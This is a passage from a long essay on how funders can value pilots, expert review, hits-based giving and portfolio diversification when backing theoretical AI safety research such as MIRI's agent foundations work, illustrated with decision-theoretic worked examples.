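The funder can learn whether the research line deserves more money even if no developer ever uses the definition. An attempt that shows why a definition cannot apply to neural networks may be useless to engineers but still save the funder millions. If the funder publishes what it learned, as Open Philanthropy did with its review of MIRI, other donors can save money too.

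The value of a pilot is what the funder learns from it. What developers learn is included elsewhere in the calculation, as part of the payoff if the research succeeds.

### The most that any investigation can be worth

Suppose a research programme costs $5 million. It has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding and doing 60 units of good, and otherwise it does none. The same $5 million spent elsewhere does 10 units of good for certain. The programme's expected value is 0.1 × 60 = 6 units, so a funder who has to decide today should spend the money elsewhere.

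Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, define the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) by imagining an ideal experiment that reveals the truth. If a is the choice, θ the true state of the world and u(a, θ) the value of making that choice in that state, then:

EVPI = E[max over a of u(a, θ)] − max over a of E[u(a, θ)]

E stands for the expected value. In the first term the funder learns the truth and then makes the best choice. In the second it has to choose first. A funder who knew the truth would back the programme in the 10 per cent of cases where it succeeds and spend the money elsewhere in the rest:

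With perfect information: 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 = 15 units
Without it: 10 units
EVPI: 15 − 10 = 5 units

Since $5 million buys 10 units elsewhere, 5 units are worth $2.5 million. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that an experiment is never worth doing if it costs more than the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Ronald Howard reached the same limit in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He imagined hiring a clairvoyant, and compared this to the ideal engine that physicists use as a benchmark for real ones. He thought the reasoning applied as much to setting up a research laboratory as to testing light bulbs.

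These calculations assume that a one in ten chance of 100 units is as good as 10 units for certain. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that, for a decision-maker who dislikes risk, the gain in utility from information may not match the highest price worth paying for it. A large foundation that spreads its money over many grants can usually ignore the difference.

Howard's main example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost first would add only 1/96, but learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide, but knowing the rival bid is much more useful because the company can then bid just below it or stay out. Learning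 both would add 29/96, more than the sum of the separate gains.

Something similar happens with definitions. Suppose the programme succeeds only if its mathematics is sound and its result applies to real AI systems. The funder thinks the first is 80 per cent likely and the second 12.5 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance of success is still 10 per cent. A perfect check of the mathematics is worth nothing, because even a pass raises the programme's expected value only to 0.125 × 60 = 7.5 units, and the money still does more good elsewhere. A perfect check of whether the result applies is worth 0.125 × (0.8 × 60 − 10) = 4.75 units, nearly the whole EVPI.

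In 2016, Open Philanthropy doubted both MIRI's technical work and its relevance, so the enthusiastic review of logical induction was worth more to Open Philanthropy than this example suggests. But a funder who already trusts a group's mathematicians gains little by asking other mathematicians to check their work.

### What a pilot is worth

Perfect information is not for sale. A funder can buy a pilot, perhaps a year's work by two researchers, and then judge the results. If z is the result, Raiffa and Schlaifer's expected value of sample information (EVSI) is:

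EVSI = E over z of [max over a of E[u(a, θ) | z]] − max over a of E[u(a, θ)]

For each result the pilot could produce, the funder works out its best choice. It then averages the values of these choices, weighting each by the probability of the result, and subtracts the value of deciding without the pilot. The difference is the expected value of sample information (EVSI). Subtracting the cost of the pilot from the EVSI gives the expected net gain.

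Suppose the pilot comes out positive for 70 per cent of good programmes and 20 per cent of bad ones:

Chance of a positive result: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 25%
Chance that the programme is good, given a positive result: 0.07 / 0.25 = 28%
Expected value of funding it then: 0.28 × 60 = 16.8 units
EVSI: 0.25 × (16.8 − 10) = 1.7 units

After a negative result, the programme has only a 4 per cent chance of being good, so the funder spends the money elsewhere, as it would have done without the pilot. The pilot's whole value of 1.7 units, or $850,000, therefore comes from positive results, and the pilot is worth running only if it costs less than that.

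Now suppose that half of all bad programmes also get a positive pilot result. A positive result then raises the chance that the programme is good from 10 to about 13.5 per cent, and the programme's expected value to about 8.1 units. That is still less than the 10 units the money would yield elsewhere, so the funder spends it elsewhere whatever the result. The pilot is worth nothing to the funder because what it reveals about the programme cannot change the decision.

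To change the decision, a positive result has to raise the chance of success above 10/60, or one in six. In odds, the funder starts at 1 to 9 and needs better than 1 to 5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the result if the programme is good divided by the chance of seeing it if the programme is bad.

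(1/9) × likelihood ratio > 1/5
Likelihood ratio > 9/5 = 1.8

A positive result is 3.5 times as likely from a good programme as from a bad one in the first pilot (0.7/0.2), but only 1.4 times as likely in the second (0.7/0.5). If 70 per cent of good programmes come out positive, the pilot has value only if fewer than about 39 per cent of bad ones do. Applicants who know which result will get their grant renewed have a reason to produce it however they can, which could easily raise the rate for bad programmes from 20 per cent to 39 per cent.

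The required ratio also depends on where the funder starts. Here is the value of perfect information and of the first pilot, in units, for funders who begin with different opinions of the same programme:

| Starting chance of success | Perfect information | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 6 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 0 |

Information is most valuable to a funder who is close to undecided. This pilot is useful only to a funder who initially puts the chance that the definition is useful at between about 5 and 35 per cent. A more sceptical funder would decline to fund the work even after a positive result, and a more confident one would fund it even after a negative result. Fourfold disagreements about this chance are normal for this research, so if one reviewer put it at 2 per cent and another at 8 per cent, they would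 disagree about whether the pilot had any value.

A funder can also lose most of the value of its evidence by choosing a poor decision rule. Suppose three reviewers judge the programme independently, each with the 70 and 20 per cent rates of the first pilot. If the funder backs the programme only when at least two of them are positive, their reviews are worth about 3 units. If it requires only one positive review, it will back almost half of all bad programmes, and the reviews are worth less than 0.5 units.

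### Dewey's 10 per cent is a different number

The 10 per cent in the worked example is the chance that this programme, with this money, does the 60 units of good. Dewey assumed that HRAD had already matured when estimating 10 per cent, so using that estimate in the formula would badly overstate a grant's value.

Suppose the field has a 30 per cent chance of maturing in time without the grant and a 32 per cent chance with it. The chance that the grant makes the difference is then 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2 per cent, a fiftieth of the figure in the example. With a payoff of 60 units, the grant would be worth 0.12 units. The payoff would have to be 5,000 units for the grant to match the 10 units available elsewhere. Someone who thinks HRAD could help prevent a global catastrophe may well believe the payoff is that large, but they would then need to defend that estimate to justify the grant.

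### Small first grants

The pilot can also be the first instalment of the programme, rather than an extra cost as assumed so far. A funder then spends $500,000 now and decides whether to spend the other $4.5 million after seeing the result. If the result is positive, the funder continues and can expect 16.8 units. If it is negative, the funder spends the $4.5 million elsewhere and gets 9 units.

Fund the whole programme now: 6 units
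Spend everything elsewhere: 10 units
Start small, then decide: 0.25 × 16.8 + 0.75 × 9 = 10.95 units

The first stage of a programme can therefore be worth funding even when the programme as a whole is not. It gives the funder what people in finance call an option, the right to continue without the obligation. Once the first $500,000 is spent, the rest of the programme has to beat 9 units instead of 10, so the likelihood ratio a positive result needs to justify continuing falls from 1.8 to about 1.6.

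*Sequential Decisions* gives the general theorem that putting off a final decision is strictly better than making it now if the delay lets someone see free evidence that might change it. But evidence about research is seldom free, and waiting can do harm if the research is urgent.

The option is valuable only if the funder will stop after a negative result. Funders get to know the people they support and may not want to end a grant that pays those people's salaries. In this example, each renewal after a negative result reduces an expected 9 units to 2.4. If the funder renews more than about one time in five after such a result, starting small is worse than never starting. Open Philanthropy's one-year first grant to MIRI looked like such an option, though without a precise condition for stopping.

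Short grants also make it hard for research groups to hire. A group with one year of funding has good reason to choose problems that will produce results by the end of the year, so a short pilot may only test how well the group can write up small results, when the funder wanted to know about the large result.

Dewey also gave learning as a reason to keep HRAD at about its existing size, along with giving other AI researchers a chance to discover and support it. Learning is a good reason to maintain a minimum team size but a weak reason to expand. Doubling the team may double the research but not what the funder learns, because one convincing demonstration would answer most of Dewey's question.

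Dewey said he would think better of HRAD if somebody demonstrated that a complete mathematical description of an AI system could be used to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. He considered this the most likely way for his opinion to improve. A funder can estimate how often good and bad programmes would achieve this. Dewey was much vaguer about support from AI researchers, and admitted that he did not know how many strong advocates it would take to change his mind. A funder cannot work out what a survey of researchers would be worth until it settles on a number.

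### How much expert review tells a funder

Most funders judge a pilot by sending the results to experts. The best evidence on whether experts can pick good research comes from medicine, which has enough grants for statistical analysis. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) compared reviewers' scores with later results for more than 130,000 grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They found that a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 points on the percentile scale) went with 15 per cent fewer citations, even after they allowed for the applicant's record and institution. The economist Lars Lefgren said this suggested that reviewers "do on average have a clue" (*A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, Science News).

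The reviewers were somewhat better at spotting exceptional work, which is what a funder of definitional research most wants to find. According to figures from the study quoted by the blog Nintil, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22 per cent fewer publications in the top 0.1 per cent.

That effect is real but small for this purpose. If the relationship also holds in the other direction, a score one standard deviation better is associated with about 28 per cent more top publications. For rare successes, this is a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.3, well below the 1.8 in the worked example. To reach 1.8, a proposal would need to score about 2.4 standard deviations better than average.

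In the same data, peer review scores are poor predictors of how productive a single grant will be. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the applications that scored in the top 20 percentiles and found that the scores explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. This does not contradict Li and Agha, because a weak tendency can be clear across 130,000 grants and still be nearly useless for choosing between two.

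Both analyses cover proposals that had already done well in review. Reviewers might be much better at separating good proposals from poor ones, but the evidence for that is modest too. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* discusses Park, Lee and Kim's comparison of proposals above NIH's usual funding threshold with a batch below it. Those above it did better, though not by an enormous amount.

Reviewers also disagree a great deal. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. With a single review per application, differences between the applications accounted for only 18 to 29 per cent of the variation in scores, and the rest came from differences between reviewers or chance. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised the applications' share to between 50 and 65 per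 cent. Researchers often treat 75 per cent as good. To reach that level, the Norwegian Cancer Society would need 8 reviewers per application, and the Foundation Dam, another of the funders, would need 14.

Specialists in an application's subject disagreed more than general panel members did, by about 15 per cent of the average disagreement, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. Reviewers who consistently disagreed accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so a funder can't solve the problem by dropping a few eccentric reviewers. Some disagreement is useful, since two specialists may notice different faults. But a funder that bases a large decision on one review, as Open Philanthropy largely did in 2017, is relying on the least dependable form of expert review.

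Agreement between reviewers is sometimes better than this. Experts who scored proposals for the European Union's Marie Curie research grants agreed closely even before they met to discuss them, according to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*. That is reassuring about consistency, but the scores could still be wrong, because experts with the same training can make the same mistakes.

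Reviewers agree much more often about bad work than about good work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81 or 82 per cent of the time on whether a weaker application deserved funding, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the time for the top-scoring applications. Expert review is therefore more useful to a funder who is inclined to fund the work and wants to catch weak proposals. A sceptical funder, like the one in the worked example, can gain only from a trustworthy positive result, which reviewers are less able to provide.

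None of these studies looked at definitional research. Its reviewers have fewer shared standards than medical researchers and no citation record that would show who had judged well, so I would not expect them to do better. Expert review is best used as one signal among several. A favourable review with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 would not change the funder's decision on its own, and neither would another sign with a ratio of 1.5, such as an outside team choosing to use the definition. If the two are independent, their combined ratio is 1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95, which is enough to change the decision.

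### If good and bad pilots look the same

The most damaging objection is that definitional pilots reveal almost nothing about whether a programme is good. After a year, a good programme and a bad one may both have a few theorems, a draft paper and no users. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the pilot is worthless whatever the funder believed beforehand. MIRI has warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed even by substantial progress, which supports the objection.

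But a pilot can be worth something even if it usually shows nothing. Its value depends on how much more often good programmes produce the rare positive result than bad ones do. Suppose reviewers admire only 20 per cent of good programmes and 5 per cent of bad ones, as in the earlier illustration of MIRI's view. The likelihood ratio of an admiring review is 4, and the EVSI is 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 − 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.55 units, or $275,000. If the figures are 5 per cent and 1 per cent, the ratio rises to 5, but the value falls to 0.16 units, or $80,000. The objection is therefore a reason to make pilots cheap, and it rules them out only when good and bad programmes are about equally likely to produce a positive result.

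Some definitions are much easier to test than others. Researchers tried Ward's definition of deception in small games and on language models in the year it came out, and a funder could have learned a good deal from that for little money. There is no comparable way to test a theory of how an ideal agent should reason about itself.

For theories of that kind, the most useful evidence may come from outside the research. Dewey wrote that much of his remaining confidence in HRAD came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the systems of 2017, and that he did not know how to get much evidence about HRAD's usefulness in that case. A pilot would not have helped him there, but he could wait and see how AI developed. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI develops in an unfamiliar way, and that a programme has a 40 per cent chance of success if it does and 2.5 per cent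 if it does not. The overall chance of success is again 10 per cent. A funder who can wait to see which happens gains 0.2 × (0.4 × 60 − 10) = 2.8 units, or $1.4 million.

That is the most a funder should pay to keep a small research group together in the meantime, and only if the group would be hard to re-form later and could still finish in time. The figure falls as the unfamiliar route comes to look less likely. AI has stayed with deep learning since Dewey wrote, and a funder who now thought that route only 5 per cent likely should pay no more than $350,000.

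For some programmes, neither a pilot nor outside events would help show whether the definition is useful. A funder then has no reason to make a small exploratory grant, because it would learn nothing from it. It should decide on its present estimate of the chance of success. In the worked example, that means funding the whole programme if the chance is above one in six and funding nothing if it is below.

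## Hits-based giving and the spread of bets across a portfolio

A funder that can learn little from a pilot can still make many grants and hope that a few large successes make up for the failures. Open Philanthropy reasoned this way in 2017, when it gave MIRI $3.75 million while remaining sceptical of the research. Holden Karnofsky gave the fullest statement of the idea in a 2016 essay, when he was one of two people who had to approve every Open Philanthropy grant.

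### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky starts from expected value. He would find a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths as promising as one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. This makes a funder neutral about risk but doesn't favour risky grants, so he adds three reasons to expect that many of the best grants will be risky.

The first reason is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on farming in poor countries, which many people believe set off the Green Revolution and saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, advised by Margaret Sanger, was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States backed long-term legal projects with no way of predicting success, and changed the legal profession. One such success could make up for many failures. Karnofsky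 admits that these examples may suffer from survivorship bias, since people remember successes and forget failures. He replies that, before they made the grants, all these donors would probably have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists in their areas. That limits how many donors he could have picked from, but each may have made hundreds of grants, and he doesn't know how many failed.

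He also argues that philanthropists are well placed to take risks. They have less money than governments, but they don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to voters, so they can support ideas that are unproven, slow or hard to explain. He compares philanthropy with venture capital, where investors expect most of their profit to come from a few companies.

If Karnofsky is right, a funder looking for hits can't insist on sensible requirements like strong evidence, a high chance of success or expert agreement, because the best opportunities may meet none of them. He would look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, study them deeply or trust somebody who has, and leave each decision to very few people. He would then support strong leaders with few conditions. He would ask how much good a project could do if it fully succeeded, and how much damage it could do if it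 was misguided.

Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *Hits-Based Giving* keeps most of this argument, including the example of the 500 deaths, but is more cautious. The funder now suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats uncertainty as a practical reason to prefer safer grants. Its staff forecast the odds that a grant will succeed and track how the forecasts turn out. It expects many grants to do about as well as predicted, whereas Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy would fail. It also acknowledges that its funding for gene drives against malaria advanced the science but hasn't yet saved lives, and that governments never authorised most of the pandemic spending its grantees argued for.

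The most important change for definitional research is a new condition: "If we aren't sure what 'success' would look like, we don't fund the project." In 2016, Karnofsky's ideal grant required only that a well-informed staff member be very excited about an unusual researcher. Applicants now need clear goals and outputs that others can recognise. Researchers working on a definition of deception can meet this condition by promising a test that separates lies from honest mistakes, but those who hope to make people less confused about agency will find it much harder.

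The funder also admits to optimism. If its estimates of success tend to be twice as high as they should be, a grant that seems worth twice its cost only breaks even.

### Whether the argument covers definitional research

Karnofsky's reasoning applies to definitional research only if a few successes are enormous, failures lose little more than the grant money, and the funder can choose projects better than chance.

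If a grant has a 1 per cent chance of success, the success has to be worth at least 100 times what the same money would achieve elsewhere. Returns in venture capital can be very uneven. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites data on funds that returned more than five times their investors' money, where about 20 per cent of deals produced about 90 per cent of the returns. The big wins of the best funds returned roughly 70 times the investment, compared with 20 times for average funds.

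The evidence from philanthropy is more mixed. The same post cites an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which the most cost-effective global health intervention was 60 times better than the median. But it also describes a 2018 study by the research group Rethink Priorities, which compared vaccine research with giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity with strong evidence behind it. Research on the best vaccines did only about twice as well as the charity if 60 per cent of people were vaccinated, and up to 30 times as well if the vaccine eradicated smallpox. Four of the seven vaccine programmes looked considerably worse than the charity. Even a famous success may therefore beat a good safe grant by much less than a factor of 100.

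Definitional research has had some very large successes. Soares cited Shannon's theory of information and Turing's theory of computation when he defended HRAD, and it is hard to put an upper limit on their value. But a funder should count only the difference its money makes. Brian Tomasik, whose doubts the post also reports, argues that if an opportunity is extraordinarily good, someone else might have funded it anyway. If other researchers would have found the same definition five years later, the grant's benefit is having it five years sooner. For an unpopular subject such as agent foundations, this discount is probably small, since few other funders want to pay for the work.

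Failed grants may also do harm. In Karnofsky's example, a failed grant accomplishes nothing. A commenter on the post objects that shareholders in a limited company can't lose more than they invested, but an AI research project can spread dangerous information, speed up AI development or worsen competition between laboratories. Wei Dai had a similar worry about decision theory. Definitions carry a further risk, because a developer who trusts a test for deception may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

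A small chance of harm can be enough to change the decision. Suppose a $500,000 grant with a 2 per cent chance of a $50 million benefit also has a 1 per cent chance of doing $50 million of damage:

Expected value: 0.02 × $50 million − 0.01 × $50 million = $500,000

The grant now only breaks even. Making 20 such grants doesn't help, because the expected harms add up just as the expected benefits do. Karnofsky and Coefficient Giving both say that a funder should consider the worst plausible case, so they can accept this objection without giving up the approach. But the harm is hard to estimate. A narrow definition, such as one of deception, does little to help anyone building more powerful AI, while a general theory of reasoning might help them a lot. A funder of such a theory should have some reason to think that safety researchers would benefit first.

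Hits-based giving requires skill in choosing grants as well as a tolerance for failure. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* reports that the best venture funds lost money on a larger share of their deals than some less successful funds did, but made up for it by finding more big winners, and bigger ones. A philanthropist who copies their tolerance for failure without their ability to find winners will have more failures, without more big successes to make up for them.

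Reviewers of medical grants were slightly able to identify exceptional work in advance. A score one standard deviation better than average gave a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 for such work. If 1 per cent of definitional proposals would become hits, a funder choosing proposals with such scores would find hits about 1.3 per cent of the time. To break even, a hit would then need to be worth 77 times the alternative use of the money, down from 100. That improvement is useful, but it isn't enough to justify funding a field whose hits are worth only ten times as much as a safe grant.

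### Twenty grants without a hit

Suppose an optimist puts the chance that a grant for definitional research becomes a hit at 5 per cent, and a pessimist puts it at 1 per cent. A funder might hope to settle the disagreement by looking at results. Suppose it makes 20 such grants, each with the same independent chance of becoming a hit, and none of them does.

Chance of no hits if the optimist is right: 0.95^20 ≈ 36%
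Chance of no hits if the pessimist is right: 0.99^20 ≈ 82%
Likelihood ratio: 82 / 36 ≈ 2.3

Twenty failures in a row are therefore only about 2.3 times as likely if the pessimist is right as if the optimist is. A funder who began undecided between the two should now think the pessimist has about a 70 per cent chance of being right. Yet the decision to continue depends on which of them is right. If a hit is worth 50 times the cost of a grant, a funder who pays for 20 grants can expect a return worth the cost of 50 grants on the optimist's figures, but only 10 on the pessimist's.

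A single hit would be just as inconclusive. Exactly one hit in 20 grants has a probability of 38 per cent if the optimist is right and 17 per cent if the pessimist is, which favours the optimist by the same 2.3 to 1. It takes a much longer record to separate them:

| Grants with no hit | Chance at 5% each | Chance at 1% each | Ratio in the pessimist's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
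| 20 | 36% | 82% | 2.3 |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 7.9 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 62 |

One hundred grants of $500,000 each would cost $50 million. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. At that rate, it would need more than four years to fund the grants, even if it spent that whole budget on definitional research.

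Slow payoffs make the record even weaker evidence. If only half of the eventual hits are visible when the funder looks, the chance of seeing a hit from each grant is 2.5 per cent on the optimist's estimate and 0.5 per cent on the pessimist's. A run of 20 grants without a visible hit is then only 1.5 times as likely if the pessimist is right as it is if the optimist is right.

Funders have made far too few grants to judge definitional research by counting hits. The lack of a great success so far doesn't refute its supporters, but they also can't cite one success, such as logical induction, as proof that funding more of it will be worthwhile.

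### Can hits-based giving excuse any grant?

Karnofsky expects outsiders to think that hits-based grants are often poor decisions based on speculation, thin evidence and the enthusiasm of a small circle. He is prepared to make a grant that many of his friends strongly support and few other people care about. A bad grant to friends looks the same, and neither expert criticism nor failure would distinguish the two, because the funder expected both.

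Karnofsky replies that people can tell arrogance from a willingness to take risks. A funder that isn't arrogant admits its doubts, works hard to understand the case against its own ideas, and doesn't deceive or coerce anyone. It also publishes the main pros and cons, the premises that matter most, and what a reader could do to reach a confident opinion. Open Philanthropy did most of this in its review of MIRI. These are good standards of conduct, but a funder can meet them and still choose projects no better than chance. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford calls this "random giving" and expects it to do about as well as the average project in its field. That average may be worse than a proven charity, even if the field's best projects are far better.

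A funder can avoid this charge by giving estimates that would lead it to reject some proposals. Open Philanthropy wrote of "a nontrivial chance" of extreme value from MIRI, which could mean 1 per cent or 10 per cent. If a funder estimates a 3 per cent chance of a benefit worth 60 times the cost, critics can dispute either figure, and the funder can turn down a proposal with a 1 per cent chance of the same benefit. Coefficient Giving's minimum expected return for a grant works this way, provided that staff don't raise their estimates to get a favourite project past it.

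Keeping track of forecasts should discourage that, but forecasts of rare hits are almost impossible to check, for the same reason that 20 failures are such weak evidence. Forecasts of more likely, nearer-term events are much easier to check. For example, a grant officer might give a 40 per cent chance that a group outside the project will use the definition within two years. After 20 or 30 such forecasts, any tendency to be too optimistic would start to show.

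In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Hurford proposed testing the approach by taking the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, adding up the good done by their greatest successes, and dividing it by everything they had spent. He would be convinced if the result was about as good as giving cash to poor people. He also considered comparing foundations that look for hits with government agencies that prefer proven programmes. He offered $1,500 for the work, later raised it to $2,000, and found a volunteer. In August 2017 he reported that the project wasn't feasible, because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually started after 2000.

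Coefficient Giving now describes several of its hits. It began supporting David Baker's protein design lab in 2017, and the lab's tools helped Baker win a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Groups it funded to campaign against cages for hens have won commitments from more than 2,700 companies. These successes are impressive, but they don't give the success rate, which also depends on how many comparable grants led nowhere. None of them is in AI safety. A funder of definitional research could easily do better than the old foundations by recording, for every grant, what it cost, what the staff expected and who later used the result.

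### Spreading money over different assumptions

The calculations so far treat each grant as a separate bet. In practice, several definitional projects may depend on the same assumption and fail together if it is wrong.

*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) argues that funders should spread their money over different assumptions about future AI, because nobody knows what it will look like. Researchers who assume that future systems will resemble current ones tend to run experiments on current systems, while those who doubt this more often try to derive safety from first principles. Researchers also disagree about whether an advanced AI will be a single unified agent or a collection of separately trained parts, and about how abstractly to treat each problem.

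Researchers can try to define a concept directly or let an AI system learn it from people. One paper Krakovna mentions defined an AI's impact by breaking the world down into about 20 billion variables, while another used human feedback to teach a system to do a backflip, which is difficult to specify. She thinks direct definitions are unlikely to work on their own, but they can give some idea of the ideal that a learned version should approximate. She also wanted a more abstract account of "side effects", since researchers were already training systems to avoid them without having settled what they were. But she thought work on reward hacking, where a system finds an unintended way to score well, was already too abstract and needed experiments.

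Krakovna values a line of research if it covers a reasonable assumption that others neglect. She called MIRI's work controversial, but useful because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. Mia Glaese of OpenAI likewise called for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches" in a British government press release of February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

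An example shows how much spreading bets can matter. Suppose each of 20 projects rests on a main assumption that has a 25 per cent chance of being true. Each project has a 20 per cent chance of success if its assumption is true and no chance if it is false, so its overall chance is 5 per cent, as the optimist believed.

| How the 20 projects are spread | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit |
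|---|---|---|
| All on one assumption | 1 | 25% |
| Five on each of four independent assumptions | 1 | 52% |
| Each on its own independent assumption | 1 | 64% |

Spreading the projects doubles the chance of at least one success without changing the expected number of successes. Spreading them increases the portfolio's expected value when later successes add less than the first. The first good definition of deception, for example, is worth much more than the second because engineers need only one that works. A funder that cares only about the number of hits should be indifferent to spreading.

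Concentration also makes failure weaker evidence about whether the funder's optimism was justified. If all 20 projects share one assumption and none succeeds, the evidence favours the pessimist by only about 1.1 to 1, compared with 2.3 to 1 for independent projects. The most likely explanation is that the shared assumption was false.

Definitional projects can depend on the same assumptions even when their subjects look different. Papers on decision theory, logical uncertainty and self-reference may all assume that an advanced AI will behave enough like an ideal reasoner for theorems about ideal reasoners to apply to it. Almost every definitional project also depends on developers having time to use the result and wanting to use it. Funding ten such papers by ten different groups could therefore be close to making a single bet.

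A funder can spread its bets better within definitional research. Ward's definition of deception depends on language models having stable beliefs. Kosoy's programme depends on a mathematical account of deep learning, and logical induction depends on a way to turn its long-run guarantee into a guarantee about a real machine. These requirements are different enough that one project could succeed while the others fail.

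Krakovna's argument doesn't determine how much funding each assumption deserves, though. Funders have a reason to give some support to a group that is the only one exploring an assumption, but the amount should also depend on how likely the assumption is to be true. For example, the continued success of deep learning has weakened the case for large grants to research based on the assumption that advanced AI will be very different from current systems.

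She also suggests choosing by lottery among the proposals that pass a quality check. This fits the evidence that reviewers agree much more often on which applications are bad than on which of the good ones are best. A lottery would lose the benefit of whatever small skill reviewers have in ranking good proposals, but it would keep their shared tastes from filling the portfolio with one kind of project.

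### Long grants that tolerate early failure

The terms of a grant may affect how many hits it produces. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biology in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, gave scientists long-term, flexible support and tolerated early failure. NIH grants had short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance, and renewal rules that penalized failure.

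The working paper followed 73 life scientists, appointed by HHMI between 1993 and 1995, through 2006, according to an MIT article reposted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009). These scientists were already well regarded, so comparing them with average NIH grantees would have proved little. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared them with winners of other prestigious early-career awards, including the Pew, Searle and Packard scholarships, as Slate explains.

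To make the comparison fairer, they estimated how likely each scientist was to receive an HHMI appointment and gave more weight to people in the comparison group who closely resembled the appointees. They also compared changes in each group's output over time, so that a scientist who had always published more than others would not count as a success for HHMI. The HHMI scientists went on to produce high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists. Their research also moved in new directions, which suggests that the terms encouraged them to explore.

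Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished". This is a plausible explanation, but the study can't isolate it. HHMI scientists received a package that included prestige, flexible money and time, and any part of it could have helped. And if HHMI's selectors could spot people who were about to do their best work, some of the later improvement would have happened anyway. Statistical matching on past records can't fully remove that effect.

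The lesson also applies only to people with excellent records in a field with established standards. Biologists can find out by experiment that an idea is wrong, but a theorist with seven years of funding and no such test might pursue a mistake for longer. And a highly cited definition may still be useless to anyone trying to make an AI system safe.

Still, the study is a serious warning to funders who want frequent proof of progress. Small pilot grants save money only if the funder is willing to stop after a bad result, and Azoulay thinks that threat discourages exploration. A reasonable compromise is to use a short pilot to choose a group and then fund that group for several years without yearly deliverables. The funder could still decline to renew the grant at the end. It would lose the chance to stop in the second or third year, but that is a small loss if it would have learned little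 from those years' results.

### What funders pay for in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent public call in this area is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million, and new partners brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, an average of about £450,000 each. AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives the range as £50,000 to £1 million.

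The first stage eliminated most applicants. About one application in eight reached the shortlist, and about six in ten of those received money. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first-stage results, so these decisions had to be quick. An unfamiliar theoretical idea may well take longer than that to explain. The shortlisted teams, by contrast, had four weeks to improve their proposals with help from an AISI researcher.

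UK AISI judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the quality of the team. Its *How to apply* asks for "clear, tangible outputs" that could contribute to real applications, policy or the safe development of AI, and for a plan to get the findings to the people who would use them. Definitional researchers can meet these requirements if they name a user for their work. AISI pays monthly in arrears, and only after grantees report on their milestones. These terms protect public money, but they are much closer to the NIH's in Azoulay's study than to HHMI's.

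The programme is nevertheless open to theory. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists the subjects roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and the funded projects include work in mathematics, learning theory and economics. Two of the programme's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, support it because they want provable guarantees. Lincoln argues that such guarantees suit a problem where the solution must withstand optimisation pressure, meaning that a capable system may search for any gap in it. Nobody can prove that a system has a property without first defining the property exactly, so this is a good argument for funding definitions as part of a larger proof.

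AISI's announcement doesn't give the share of the £27 million that went to theory. It describes three projects, none of which is mainly an attempt to define a concept. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect. A team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is using the mathematics of incentives and information to study how to control AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The economists' project is the most theoretical, but it is also meant to be useful to developers and policymakers.

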